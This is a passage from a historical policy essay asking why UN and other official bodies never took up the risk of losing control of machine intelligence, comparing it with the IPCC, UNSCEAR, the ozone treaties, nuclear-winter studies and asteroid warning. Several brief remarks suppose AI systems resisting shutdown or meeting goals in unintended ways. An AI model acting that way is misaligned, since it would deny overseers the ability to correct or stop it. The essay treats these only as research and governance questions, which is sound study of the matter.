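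The Berlin workshop took place two months after the Villach conference. ATAS's mandate would have suited machine intelligence well, but it had no group of scientists like the one at Villach, who had reached a joint view and wanted to pass it on. ATAS collected essays, as did later bulletins. UNCTAD's *New Approaches To Science And Technology Cooperation And Capacity Building* had volunteer contributors, some writing in a personal capacity.

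The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) studied AI directly. Its regional and country studies branch followed industrial trends in rich countries to see what opportunities and problems they might create for poorer ones. UNIDO's *The Impact of Expert Systems* (1986) surveys how companies were using these programs, from finding minerals to checking claims for unfair dismissal. Rich governments were funding AI again by then, mainly because they feared Japanese competition.

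UNIDO worried mainly that poorer countries would fall further behind, at least for a while. Their software firms would face stronger competitors, and industry in rich countries would need less skilled labour. Poorer countries also had fewer experts whose knowledge programmers could put into a system. UNIDO was hopeful about the longer run, because a cheap and portable program might make up for a shortage of specialists. It also worried that exaggerated advertising could lead to disappointment, and cited a survey of 43 systems in Britain and the United States, only one of which had had "a genuine commercial impact".

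UNIDO's paper does not mention loss of control, even where it discusses related subjects. The branch described systems for defence and currency trading, where information arrives faster than a human expert can handle, and considered this a good reason to use a machine. Wiener had seen the same difference in speed as the source of the danger. The branch also named Turing as a founder of AI as a science, but did not mention that he had expected machines to take control.

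UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, hosted a large international conference on computing in Paris in 1959. In 1998 it founded a commission on the ethics of science and technology, which seems an obvious place to study AI. In 2005 the commission published a report on the precautionary principle, whose working definition calls for action when human activity may lead to morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain. A panel on AI risk could have started from that definition. But the commission did not publish its report on the ethics of robots until 2017.

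UNESCO also published *Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies*, a report on the internet and emerging innovations. According to IT Pro's *Technology could hurt human rights, says UNESCO study*, UNESCO warned that the spread of new technologies could damage human rights. Abdul Waheed Khan, an assistant director-general, wrote that technology was changing so fast that decision-makers had little time to anticipate one wave before the next arrived. He was worried that people would lose control of events because legislators fell behind, not because machines acted against their owners.

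### Mandate, experts or evidence?

The bodies' mandates explain some of these omissions. ALPAC's sponsors wanted to know about translation, and a UNIDO branch that studied industry had no reason to write about runaway machines. Mandate explains the omission in the 1974 study less well. A machine that escaped control would certainly be a use of electronics affecting the rights of the person, and the Secretariat already counted the right to life among the rights at stake when it discussed fire stations. It had also asked governments about possible threats, not only actual ones. The Secretariat itself chose to exclude machines that reproduce human decision-making.

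The lack of experts mattered more there. No panel of AI researchers wrote or reviewed the addendum, as far as its notes show. On AI, the Secretariat cited a management chapter by Herbert Simon and a reference guide for managers, but neither Wiener nor Good, though both had been in print for years. UNIDO used an even narrower range of sources, with six of its 31 references to one trade newspaper, *Computer Weekly*. Someone who had read Wiener could have changed a paragraph in either document at no extra expense, though recognised AI specialists might not have done so, since the AAAI panel later thought loss of control unlikely.

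The Secretariat's stated reason was thin evidence, which was fair in 1974. But elsewhere in the addendum it included concerns on little evidence. For example, it reported the fear that criminals might use computer simulations to work out the combination of a safe, without citing a case of anyone doing so. It apparently included a worry if someone had raised it in the material the Secretariat read.

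The concerns that lasted also had people or institutions to press them. Trade unions and employers had already negotiated over automation at the International Labour Conference. National laws and commissioners protected privacy. Poorer countries had votes in the General Assembly and a UN agency for their industries. A few famous scientists wrote about the risk from machine intelligence for magazines and conferences, but none is known to have raised it with a delegation.

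This makes the first of the four steps, getting the subject into a mandate, look easier than AI's low standing would suggest. One interested government could probably have added a clause in 1968 or a paragraph in 1974, and a wider mandate would at least have obliged someone to collect the arguments. It is much more doubtful that governments would then have acted. The 1975 declaration took little from the Secretariat's work on computers in decision-making, even though that work had examples officials could recognise from their own jobs.

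## Did the climate panel create concern or follow scientific agreement?

In 1974, the year the UN Secretariat finished its study of computers, the General Assembly asked the WMO to study climate change. Governments set up a climate panel in 1988 and adopted a treaty in 1992, but nothing lasting came of the Secretariat's discussion of computers that make decisions. The usual explanation is that climate scientists came to agree and AI researchers did not.

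People who say that scientific agreement has to come first may mean any of the following:

- Nobody will found an official panel until scientists agree.
- Governments will take little notice of a panel whose experts disagree.
- A panel whose experts disagree is no use.

The IPCC's history gives fair support to the claim that governments take little notice of a divided panel, but much less to the claims that nobody would found such a panel or that it would be useless.

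### Could the panel have come sooner?

In his study of the IPCC's origins, Agrawala considers alternatives to what happened, including skipping the panel and negotiating a treaty straight after the Villach conference of October 1985. He thinks the science was good enough. The case for greenhouse warming was at least as strong as the case for ozone depletion, on which governments had signed a convention that March, and probably much stronger than the case on acid rain had been when they signed a treaty on it in 1979.

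Agreement among scientists was not enough to start negotiations on a climate treaty. Influential governments had backed treaties on ozone and acid rain before those talks began, but none had backed one on climate, where serious action might mean rebuilding the energy industries that most economies depend on. The scientists at Villach also came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves.

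Agrawala also asked whether states could have set up their panel earlier. He judged that the information available to the WMO's expert panels of 1974 and 1975 was too sketchy to justify policymakers' interest. The evidence at the First World Climate Conference in 1979 was enough to arouse interest, but not serious international concern. He puts the first real opportunity right after Villach, when an international group of scientists first agreed that the problem was serious. By that reckoning, the hosts lost only a year or two by trying a small advisory group first.

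This is a serious argument against an early AI panel. In the mid-1970s climate research already had a willing UN agency, a General Assembly mandate and more than fifteen years of Keeling's measurements, and on Agrawala's account a panel was still a decade away. But his dating depends on what scientists had not agreed on before 1985.

### What was new at Villach

Scientists had agreed for some time on roughly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Franz compared the findings of the 1985 Villach conference with earlier assessments and found much the same estimates. The US academy's 1979 range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, reappeared in the findings of an earlier Villach meeting in 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1983 and the 1985 conference. The conference's background assessment gave a wider range, 1.5 to 5.5°C.

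The scientists' advice had changed much more. In 1980, participants at a meeting with the same three sponsors concluded that it was too early for any plan to manage carbon dioxide because of the uncertainties. In 1985, participants told governments that their policies on fossil fuels and energy conservation could profoundly affect how fast the planet warmed, and asked the sponsors to consider a global convention if they thought it necessary.

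One reason was the scientific conclusion that other heat-trapping gases, such as methane and the chemicals used in refrigerators, were already almost as important as carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide alone would take 90 years to produce a certain warming, and the other gases added the same amount each year, that warming would arrive in 45 years. The participants expected the combined gases to have the effect of doubled carbon dioxide as early as 2030. Jill Jäger, who took part, recalled that this made warming a problem for her own generation.

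Yet the US academy had discussed the other gases in a 1983 report and still advised caution. Thomas Malone had also urged caution in testimony to Congress in 1984, but he told the Villach conference that he had reversed his position and that it was time to start framing a convention. He mentioned the other gases, better models and the new ozone agreement. In 1983 the academy's committee had doubted that countries could agree on a climate policy because so few environmental pacts had succeeded, and the ozone convention weakened that reason for doubt.

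The hosts also influenced the conclusions. Tolba, the head of UNEP, urged the 89 participants to discuss the options open to world leaders, including a radical shift away from fossil fuels. The organisers asked scientists from 29 countries to set aside their national views. Many participants were biologists, engineers and government scientists who had to plan for the future climate. James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the conference, had heard from a provincial official who wanted to know whether bailing out drought-stricken farms was a waste of money.

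Franz's comparison suggests that Agrawala's "agreement" has two parts. Scientists broadly agreed on the likely warming by about 1980, and in 1985 they agreed that governments should act on it. The second agreement came partly from new science, but also from who attended, who had invited them and what they thought governments could achieve. A host that waits for scientists to agree that a danger is serious may be waiting for something it could help bring about.

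### The agreement had sponsors

In the early 1960s, the General Assembly asked the WMO and ICSU to develop the scientific uses of weather satellites, which led to the research programme of 1967. According to the American Institute of Physics, the international programmes of these decades mainly studied daily weather, but they brought together thousands of experts and built the cooperation that climate research later needed.

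Hosts also helped to settle disputes. From the late 1960s, some researchers expected industrial haze to cool the planet, which made it hard to say whether the climate would warm or cool. Participants at a 1975 WMO symposium concluded that smoke and dust close to the ground do not cool the lower atmosphere over land, where much of the pollution is. Agrawala reports that the cooling debate then subsided.

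The General Assembly's 1974 request led to a 1977 expert report that reaffirmed the general expectation of greenhouse warming. Skodvin cites the view that this report prompted the WMO to call the 1979 conference. The conference led to the World Climate Programme, which sponsored the Villach meetings of 1980, 1983 and 1985. UNEP paid for most of the three-year assessment behind the 1985 meeting. So the panels of the mid-1970s did not interest ministers, but they began the work that led to the scientific agreement that later did.

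The hosts paid for research and brought scientists together often enough to compare results, but they could not have produced this agreement without evidence. The theory of greenhouse warming was almost a century old, Keeling had measured the rise in carbon dioxide, and more study could have shown that cooling from haze would outweigh the warming. Without the hosts, scientists might have reached the same view some years later.

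The same arrangement could have helped with machine intelligence, since nobody was paying researchers to test whether learning programs resist being switched off. But governments already wanted better weather forecasts, and the work of improving them produced knowledge and cooperation that early climate research could use. Governments that funded AI got better chess programs and expert systems, from which they learned very little about losing control of machines. An organization hosting the AI work would have had to fund research on that risk for its own sake.

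### The advisory group

The hosts' first attempt after Villach was the six-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Its members included Bolin, the Soviet climate scientist Georgy Golitsyn and the climate modelling pioneer Syukuro Manabe. Agrawala describes their credentials as impeccable and blames the group's failure on its design. Nobody had told the members which questions to cover, and they had no duty to report to governments or even to the governing bodies of the three organisations that appointed them.

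Participants in the two workshops held under the group's name in 1987 went much further than the Villach scientists had. They proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on how fast trees can migrate to new ground. Meeting this limit might require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as two-thirds. Agrawala objects that what people should tolerate is a value judgement, which scientists have no special qualification to make. A research institute published the group's work in four volumes in 1990, but by then the IPCC's first report had overshadowed it.

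The workshops had some effect through a large conference in Toronto in June 1988, where delegates drew on the workshops' idea of setting targets and called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Franz points out that the workshop scientists thought a far larger cut was necessary, so the politicians and campaigners adopted the scientists' method but not their view of how much to cut.

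### Why governments wanted a panel

After his success with ozone, Tolba wanted a climate treaty. He wrote to George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, urging the United States to act. In 1986 a board of officials from the US agencies concerned with climate discussed his letter.

The US government was divided over a climate treaty. The EPA had warned in 1983 of potentially catastrophic warming. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. The Energy Department argued that the Villach report could not justify a treaty because government officials had not prepared the report. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive.

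An intergovernmental assessment suited the Energy Department, the White House, the EPA and the State Department. The Energy Department would get official experts, the White House could say that the problem needed more study, and the EPA and the State Department would see other countries drawn into a process that might end in a treaty. Agrawala suspects that the Energy Department had a further motive. It was running its own climate assessment, which competed with the international one for the same scientists, and its officials had tried without much success to promote their own assessment at Villach. They complained so loudly after returning home that, according to Franz, the Villach report received more American attention than it would have otherwise.

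Historians of this dispute rely heavily on *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 history by two EPA officials, Hecht and Tirpak. Agrawala, Franz and Skodvin all take their account of the Energy Department's objection from it. The EPA was on the other side of the argument, and Hecht had been involved in an early proposal for the panel. The compromise is not in doubt, but the Energy Department might have explained its reasons differently.

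In 1987 the WMO called for an intergovernmental assessment and proposed running it jointly with UNEP, partly to restrain Tolba, who had alienated some of Washington's Latin American allies during the ozone talks. ICSU dropped out, partly because its members were not governments. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist, suggested modeling the assessment on an intergovernmental panel that had dealt with a global weather experiment in the 1970s. The US representative at the WMO resisted the resulting proposal, so the United States never formally submitted it. Instead, the WMO's secretary-general sent governments a slightly altered version in March 1988.

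Several of these events were accidental. If the Energy Department had lacked a rival assessment, or if Tolba had made fewer enemies, a smaller panel of scientists led by UNEP might have assessed climate change instead. Some official review still seems likely in that case, because the problem threatened powerful industries and the agencies were already fighting over it.

Officials who wanted to delay a climate treaty therefore helped to found the IPCC. Before 2010, no head of a UN agency was calling for a treaty on AI, so no energy department or White House needed a study to delay one. Villach mattered because it gave Tolba something to demand. Without a similar demand, AI researchers could have agreed with one another and still not had a panel.

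### What did the panel add?

The IPCC did not create public concern about the climate. The 1987 report of a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland took nearly all of its account of climate change from the Villach findings, and it was reprinted twelve times in three years. In June 1988, during a severe American heat wave, the NASA scientist James Hansen testified before the Senate. So many reporters came to the Toronto conference that month that the organisers had to add press rooms. The IPCC first met in November 1988 and did not approve its first report until August 1990.

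In 1987, before the 1988 heat wave, the WMO decided to set up the IPCC, so public concern did not create the panel. Some accounts, however, credit the Toronto conference with starting it.

The panel did reach officials, especially in poorer countries. Bolin told a colleague that many governments simply did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Countries outside the OECD, the club of rich industrial states, sent delegations to the IPCC's plenary meetings in growing numbers:

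| Meeting | Countries from outside the OECD |
|---|---|
| 1988, first meeting | 14 |
| 1990, first report | 48 |
| 1995, second report | 98 |

In 1989 the IPCC spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by experts from developing countries, or roughly $3,000 a trip. In 1990 the Second World Climate Conference's *Final Conference Statement* described the panel's findings as the international consensus.

Ripert, who chaired the treaty talks, credited the IPCC with educating officials. He also told Agrawala that governments would "definitely not" have been able to negotiate and sign the climate convention without it. Agrawala gives the second claim weight because Ripert was a diplomat from a country with limited political interest in climate change, not a scientist with a reputation to defend. But Ripert had also chaired the IPCC's committee on developing countries, and he was speaking five years after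 the event. His claim that the panel educated officials is better evidence than his claim about the treaty, because he could only guess what governments would have done without the panel.

### Experts, trust and national interests

In *Introduction*, the opening article of a political science journal issue on when expert advice influences governments, Haas (1992) attributes much of this influence to what he calls epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and an idea of what policy should do.

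In Haas's explanation, officials face a problem so complicated that they cannot tell what is in their country's interest, and it often takes a crisis before they admit this and ask for help. Experts then explain the causes, which influences what officials think their country should want. Some experts take posts in ministries and international agencies, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine.

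The Villach scientists fit this description well, because a handful of them carried the same conclusions from one body to the next. Bolin directed the assessment behind the conference, sat on the advisory group and became the IPCC's first chairman. Gordon Goodman, another member of the advisory group, advised the Brundtland commission, and several people credit him with drafting its passages on climate. Bruce was a senior official in the Canadian weather service, which later hosted the Toronto conference.

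Before 2010, AI had no network with all of Haas's features. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their colleagues shared values and beliefs about the danger, but most AI researchers did not regard them as experts, and they had no agreed way to test their claims. The researchers on the AAAI panel had recognised expertise and common standards, but most of them shared the belief that people were unlikely to lose control of machines. Officials seeking advice would naturally have gone to the recognised experts.

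According to Haas, the distribution of power among states limits experts' influence, and when experts split into opposing camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds.

In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the first chapter of a 2006 book, Clark, Mitchell and Cash write that their team first assumed an assessment's influence would depend mostly on what was in the report and how believable the science was. After a round of case studies, they concluded that the process mattered more than the report, and that potential users must see an assessment as credible (scientifically sound), salient (relevant to decisions they have to make) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). All three qualities appeared to be necessary, but they did not guarantee influence.

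People judge these qualities for themselves, so one audience can accept an assessment that another rejects. Scientists found the Villach report credible, but the Energy Department rejected it as illegitimate, whatever its other motives. The IPCC gained legitimacy by giving governments a say over its summaries, but lost some credibility because critics could call those summaries political bargains. Clark and colleagues expect this kind of trade-off, in which a step that improves one quality often damages another.

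The AAAI panel had excellent researchers, but no government had asked it a question or taken part in its work. The UN's 1974 study had consulted governments, but the Secretariat had too few AI sources to make the study's one paragraph on learning machines credible. Neither early study connected loss of control to a decision that officials had to make soon.

This theory deserves some caution because Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to develop ideas, not to test them, and nearly all the cases are environmental. It is also easy to call an assessment legitimate once governments have acted on it. The theory would be more convincing if someone had asked officials what they thought of several assessments and later checked which ones they used.

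Hickmann (2014) objects that politics also influences science. His study of the ozone and climate negotiations, *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics*, found that national interests considerably affected how scientists produced key findings and how people interpreted them. If so, a government panel might report the agreement that powerful states want to hear.

Political interests appear to have influenced some parts of climate assessment. The United States chaired the IPCC's working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used the position to suggest that there was no urgent need for more action. The American study of 1983 concentrated on carbon dioxide because Congress had asked about carbon fuels and the Energy Department managed the work. But assessors with very different sponsors repeatedly estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5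 to 4.5°C of warming, which suggests that interests affected the choice of questions and the advice more than the central estimate. A panel on machine intelligence would have had no central estimate to limit how governments interpreted its findings.

### Does a panel need agreement?

The IPCC's first report is especially useful for separating the effect of scientific agreement from the effect of the host, because three working groups wrote it under the same host at the same time. One group covered climate science, another the likely impacts, and another the possible responses. According to Agrawala, the science group's summary did much to start the process that led to the 1992 treaty. The impacts and responses summaries had much less effect, because their experts agreed less, their uncertainties were larger, and many of their conclusions depended on value judgments.

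| Body | Host | Did its experts agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMO expert panels, 1974–75 | UN agency | Not yet on how serious the problem was | More research and conferences |
| Villach scientists and advisory group, 1985–86 | UN agencies and ICSU | Largely | UN agencies and scientists took up the issue, but there were no treaty talks |
| IPCC science group, 1990 | States | Largely | Treaty talks, concluded in 1992 |
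| IPCC impacts and responses groups, 1990 | States | Much less | Their summaries had little effect |

In this small set, only the group that had states as members as well as broad agreement led to a treaty. The impacts and responses groups did little despite their respected host, which counts against the claim that such a host can raise concern without agreement. The advisory group counts against the claim that agreement is enough, since it had agreement but no states as members and did not lead to a treaty.

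The pattern is suggestive, but four cases are weak evidence. By Fearon's rule, four cases and two possible causes leave 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 degree of freedom, and counting the passage of time as a third cause leaves none. The cases are also closely related, and the working groups differed in more than their level of agreement. The science group ran something like a journal's peer review, while the IPCC imposed no review on the responses group, which lawyers and negotiators dominated. Better reviewing may have added to the science group's influence.

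Even so, the comparison suggests that an early AI panel would have struggled to raise concern. Questions about machine intelligence, like those the impacts and responses groups faced, involved large uncertainties, and the conclusions depended on values. State membership might have made such a panel official without making it persuasive.

Founding a body needed much less agreement. The WMO set up its panels in 1974 and 1975, while scientists were still arguing about whether the climate would warm or cool. States themselves formed a panel for the weather experiment without any alarm about the climate. The only intergovernmental assessment of climate came after Villach, but the immediate reason for it was that American agencies could not agree on what the science meant. Tolba had used the agreement among scientists to argue for a treaty, but the disagreement among officials led to a panel instead.

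The working groups were still useful despite their disagreements. The responses group drafted elements of a possible convention, and Ripert said this saved the negotiators from starting from scratch. Skodvin adds that the group gave governments a place to argue about policy when they had no other, which may have protected the science group from political pressure. The IPCC also worked with the OECD on standard methods for countries to count their greenhouse gas emissions. More than 50 Cuban scientists received training through the panel's work, according to Roberto Acosta-Moreno of Cuba, one of the few people from developing countries to coordinate the writing of a chapter.

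An AI panel could have done some comparable work without settling when human-level AI would arrive. Its members could have agreed on how to record cases in which programs met their goals in unintended ways, or written down what evidence would change their minds. The WMO's early panels are a more realistic model than the IPCC, since they led to research long before any minister paid attention. With both climate and AI, officials may treat continued study as a reason to do nothing. The White House had hoped a climate panel would gain it time, and almost four years passed between the WMO's decision and the opening of treaty talks. With AI there were no talks to delay, so a divided panel would have done the most harm if governments had taken its doubts to mean they could stop looking into the risk.

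## Have official scientific bodies taken up other risks before the science was settled?

Climate is only one case, and Fearon advised looking for others. Since the Second World War, official bodies have also taken up radioactive fallout, ozone loss, nuclear winter and asteroid impacts, each while experts still disagreed about something important. None of these closely resembles AI risk, but they show what kinds of disagreement governments will tolerate.

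### Fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died six months later. In February 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission tried, without much success, to calm the public with a report on the effects of large explosions. That December the UN General Assembly set up the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which first met in March 1956. The UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) traces the committee to scientists who had warned their governments about fallout.

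UNSCEAR's members are states, so it was an intergovernmental scientific body 33 years before the IPCC. It began with fifteen members, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three countries then testing nuclear weapons. Some governments wanted all tests to stop at once. The testing countries found a committee that collected information much easier to accept, just as a climate panel later suited the White House.

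Experts already knew that large doses of radiation kill, and they could detect fallout in soil, milk and bone. They disagreed about small doses. Some thought that any dose does harm in proportion to its size, while others thought the body repairs the damage from doses below a threshold.

Counting deaths could not settle this. By a modern rule of thumb, a dose of one sievert raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 5 percentage points. If harm is proportional to dose, giving a million people a thousandth of a sievert each would cause

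1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 deaths.

About 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance shifts that number by around 400 either way, so nobody could detect the extra 50 deaths. Scientists still disagree about the effects of very small doses, so if the UN had waited for agreement, it would still be waiting.

The committee unanimously approved its first report in June 1958. In it, the committee estimated the harm from fallout with and without a threshold dose below which radiation is harmless, and warned that even the smallest doses might cause genetic damage. In the United Nations debate that autumn, a delegate spoke for a draft resolution that commended the report and asked the committee to continue its work. The committee published a second report in 1962. In 1963 the three testing powers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

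It is hard to say how much the reports influenced the ban. The three governments could still test underground, the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened them, and people had been protesting against fallout since before the committee existed. The reports did at least give both sides of the Cold War a set of figures that their own scientists had approved.

UNSCEAR has lasted more than seventy years. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) link its standing to its narrow job and secure position. It evaluates radiation and leaves rules to others, it reports directly to the General Assembly, and the regular UN budget pays for it. They say the drawbacks of this design are that the committee can't discuss policy options, depends on other bodies to act, and can be slow to respond to new issues.

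An AI committee modeled on UNSCEAR could have had the same budget and reporting line, but it would have struggled to find regular work. Governments could send UNSCEAR radiation readings from its first year, whatever they thought about a threshold for harm, while nobody was measuring anything relevant to losing control of machines.

### Ozone

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the chemicals are cheap, stable and harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was a danger. CFCs survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and frees chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

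Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single CFC molecule destroys thousands of ozone molecules.

UNEP's governing council backed a programme on ozone in April 1975, less than a year after the paper appeared. According to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*, estimates of the likely loss then varied widely from year to year, and some people used this to cast doubt on the whole idea. For a while the estimates mostly fell. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* (March 1984) reported that the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from 15–18 percent to 5–9 percent in 1982, and had since cut it to 2–4 percent. The newspaper said that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight" when it banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and that no expert had ever claimed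 substantial proof of a threat.

*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in the 1985 assessment hosted by the WMO, NASA and others, attributes most of the swings in model predictions to better laboratory measurements and to chemical reactions that earlier models had left out. For the chapter, several research groups ran the same scenarios. If CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 level, the models predicted an eventual loss of about 5 to 9 percent of total ozone. In a scenario where chlorine rose along with carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, which can offset some of the damage, four models gave results from a loss of 5.2 percent to a gain of 0.2 percent. The same groups agreed that constant emissions would destroy more than half of the ozone at a height of 40 kilometres, where chlorine has most of its effect.

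So in early 1985 the experts agreed on the mechanism but could not say whether the total loss would be large or almost nothing. On 22 March, 36 states meeting in Vienna adopted a convention on the ozone layer anyway, and twenty nations signed it at the time. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) commits its parties to cooperate in research and monitoring, and to limit activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to. Negotiators had not finished a protocol on CFCs, so the conference asked Tolba to restart those talks, with the aim of holding a diplomatic conference in 1987.

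Eight weeks later, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, pointed out that models had led people to expect only small changes for at least another decade. The journal had received their paper in December, so the evidence existed when the delegates signed, but few people knew about it. In September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the hole, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs.

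UNEP calls the Vienna Convention the first time nations agreed to tackle a global environmental problem before it was scientifically proven. UNEP was promoting its own treaty, but the claim is fair. However, the convention required no cuts, and the states that signed it in March 1985 promised little more than to study the problem and meet again. They accepted restrictions only after scientists reported the ozone hole. By then they had a draft protocol, a negotiating group and a target date, which they would not have had if UNEP had waited for proof.

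### Nuclear winter

Of these four risks, nuclear winter most resembles machine-intelligence risk, because it was a catastrophe that nobody had observed or could test by experiment. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks realised that smoke from burning cities and forests would block sunlight. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues put estimates of the smoke into climate models and predicted that northern land could cool by as much as 25 to 30°C.

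The physics can be sketched in a few lines. Suppose the fires produce 150 million tonnes of smoke, which spreads over half of the northern hemisphere. That is about 1.2 grams above each square metre of ground. If each gram absorbs light over an area of 3 square metres, the share of sunlight that gets through is

e^(−1.2 × 3) = e^(−3.6) ≈ 3 percent.

With a tenth as much smoke, about 70 percent of sunlight gets through. So researchers disagreed about quantities, such as how much of a city would burn, how sooty the smoke would be and how quickly rain would wash it out. They could study each of these in ordinary fires and storms, even though they could not study a nuclear war.

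The International Council of Scientific Unions hosted the main scientific study of the effects of nuclear war. Gilbert White, an American geographer involved in the study, says in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Gilbert F. White* that the organisers spent a year setting it up because they would not go ahead without both American and Soviet scientists. According to *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell, 1986), the study drew on about 100 physical scientists and 200 specialists in farming and ecology from more than 30 countries. White recalls that they deliberately left out the full human consequences, partly because the analysis was already speculative enough. The study concluded that the climatic effects of smoke could do more harm worldwide than the explosions, mainly through hunger.

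The General Assembly asked for a study of its own in December 1985. The UN's financial crisis delayed it by a year, and eleven experts met three times between March 1987 and April 1988. They included Georgy Golitsyn, who sat on the advisory group on greenhouse gases, and Thomas Malone, who had changed his mind about climate change at Villach. The United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) mostly avoids the term "nuclear winter", because newer models showed less cooling and most of the planet would not freeze. The group still unanimously found a high risk of disruption to the global environment, with widespread starvation even in countries that had not been attacked. It thought the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn this conclusion.

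The official report on nuclear winter, then a hypothetical catastrophe, came six years after the first paper on the subject and gave a clear warning that every expert on the study signed. Malone wrote in The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter* that the UN had accepted the report without dissent, and that this ended the ideological debate. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) covered the report in two sentences.

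The General Assembly invited all 159 member states to send their views by September 1989. The United Nations' *Climatic effects of nuclear war, including nuclear winter* (1989) reproduces the replies it had received, which came only from Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, Finland and Poland. None of the five had its own nuclear weapons. Egypt suggested that the Secretary-General keep track of new research and report back. Finland objected that the worst forecasts lacked a solid scientific basis, but thought that grave effects were probable and reason enough for concern. None of this led to a lasting body.

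The subject returned to the UN 35 years later. In 2023 scientists advising the members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons proposed a new study, according to Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The General Assembly agreed in December 2024, although Britain, France and Russia voted against. The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* describes a group of 21 experts who serve in a personal capacity and whose single report to the Assembly is due in 2027. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that the panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026 and had a session scheduled in Geneva that September.

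The unanimous warning probably led to so little because it gave governments nothing new to decide. They already had excellent reasons to avoid a nuclear war, and the two countries that owned nearly all the weapons were negotiating with each other outside the UN. Finland thought the public discussion had helped those negotiations, and it may have, but the discussion was well under way before the UN's experts first met. In Clark and colleagues' terms, the study was credible and legitimate but not very salient.

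The nuclear winter case suggests that better arguments alone might not have been enough for an AI panel to influence governments. The experts had far better arguments than Good or Omohundro, a respected host and no dissenters, yet governments thanked them and turned to other matters. But the case also shows that official bodies are sometimes willing to study a catastrophe that exists only in calculations.

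### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre or more across would probably cause a worldwide disaster. Such impacts are extremely rare and are not becoming more frequent. In that respect asteroids are as unpromising a subject as machine intelligence, but they have the great advantage that astronomers can count them.

A NASA group proposed a systematic search for near-Earth asteroids in 1992. Two years later, astronomers watched through telescopes as fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and in 1998 NASA undertook to find 90 percent of the large near-Earth asteroids within ten years. To measure its progress, it needed to estimate how many there were, including undiscovered ones. One way is to check how many of the asteroids found by a new search were already known. If astronomers know of 400 asteroids, and a separate search finds 300, of which 240 were already on the list, then the list seems to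 contain 240 ÷ 300 = 80 percent of the total, which is therefore about 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because bright asteroids are easier to find in both searches. In 2011 NASA reported that it had passed its target.

Craters on the Earth and the Moon show roughly how often impacts happen. If an object large enough to kill 1.5 billion people arrives once every 500,000 years, the average is 3,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies. An official can compare that figure with deaths from floods or air crashes to decide how much to spend on telescopes. The figure may be wrong by a factor of several, but nobody could have produced even a rough estimate for machine intelligence.

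The UN came in later and moved slowly. Its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space set up an action team on near-Earth objects in 2001 and a working group in 2007, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN 2014). All the bodies involved worked by consensus. In 2008, an association of astronauts submitted a report calling for a warning network and a group to plan missions to push an asteroid off course (Luu 2013, *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat*).

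In February 2013 the working group recommended both. That same month, while the delegates were meeting in Vienna, an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. The recommendations came out of twelve years of talks, though, rather than the explosion. The General Assembly welcomed them in December. The Planetary Society's *One More U.N. Step Forward on NEOs* reproduces the text, which is modest. The network was to link institutions that were largely doing the work already, and no country had to give anything up.

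### Why ozone got a treaty and forests did not

All four of these risks eventually got some official body, so they are a biased sample. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov tried to avoid this bias in *Science and International Policy* (2006) by comparing environmental treaties with cases where governments held talks but no treaty followed. His best-known comparison is between ozone and forests.

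Dimitrov distinguishes between knowledge of a problem's extent (how bad it is now), its causes, and its consequences across borders (how it will affect people in other countries), and he objects to treating them as a single quantity. He argues that only knowledge of the cross-border consequences is critical to whether states make a treaty.

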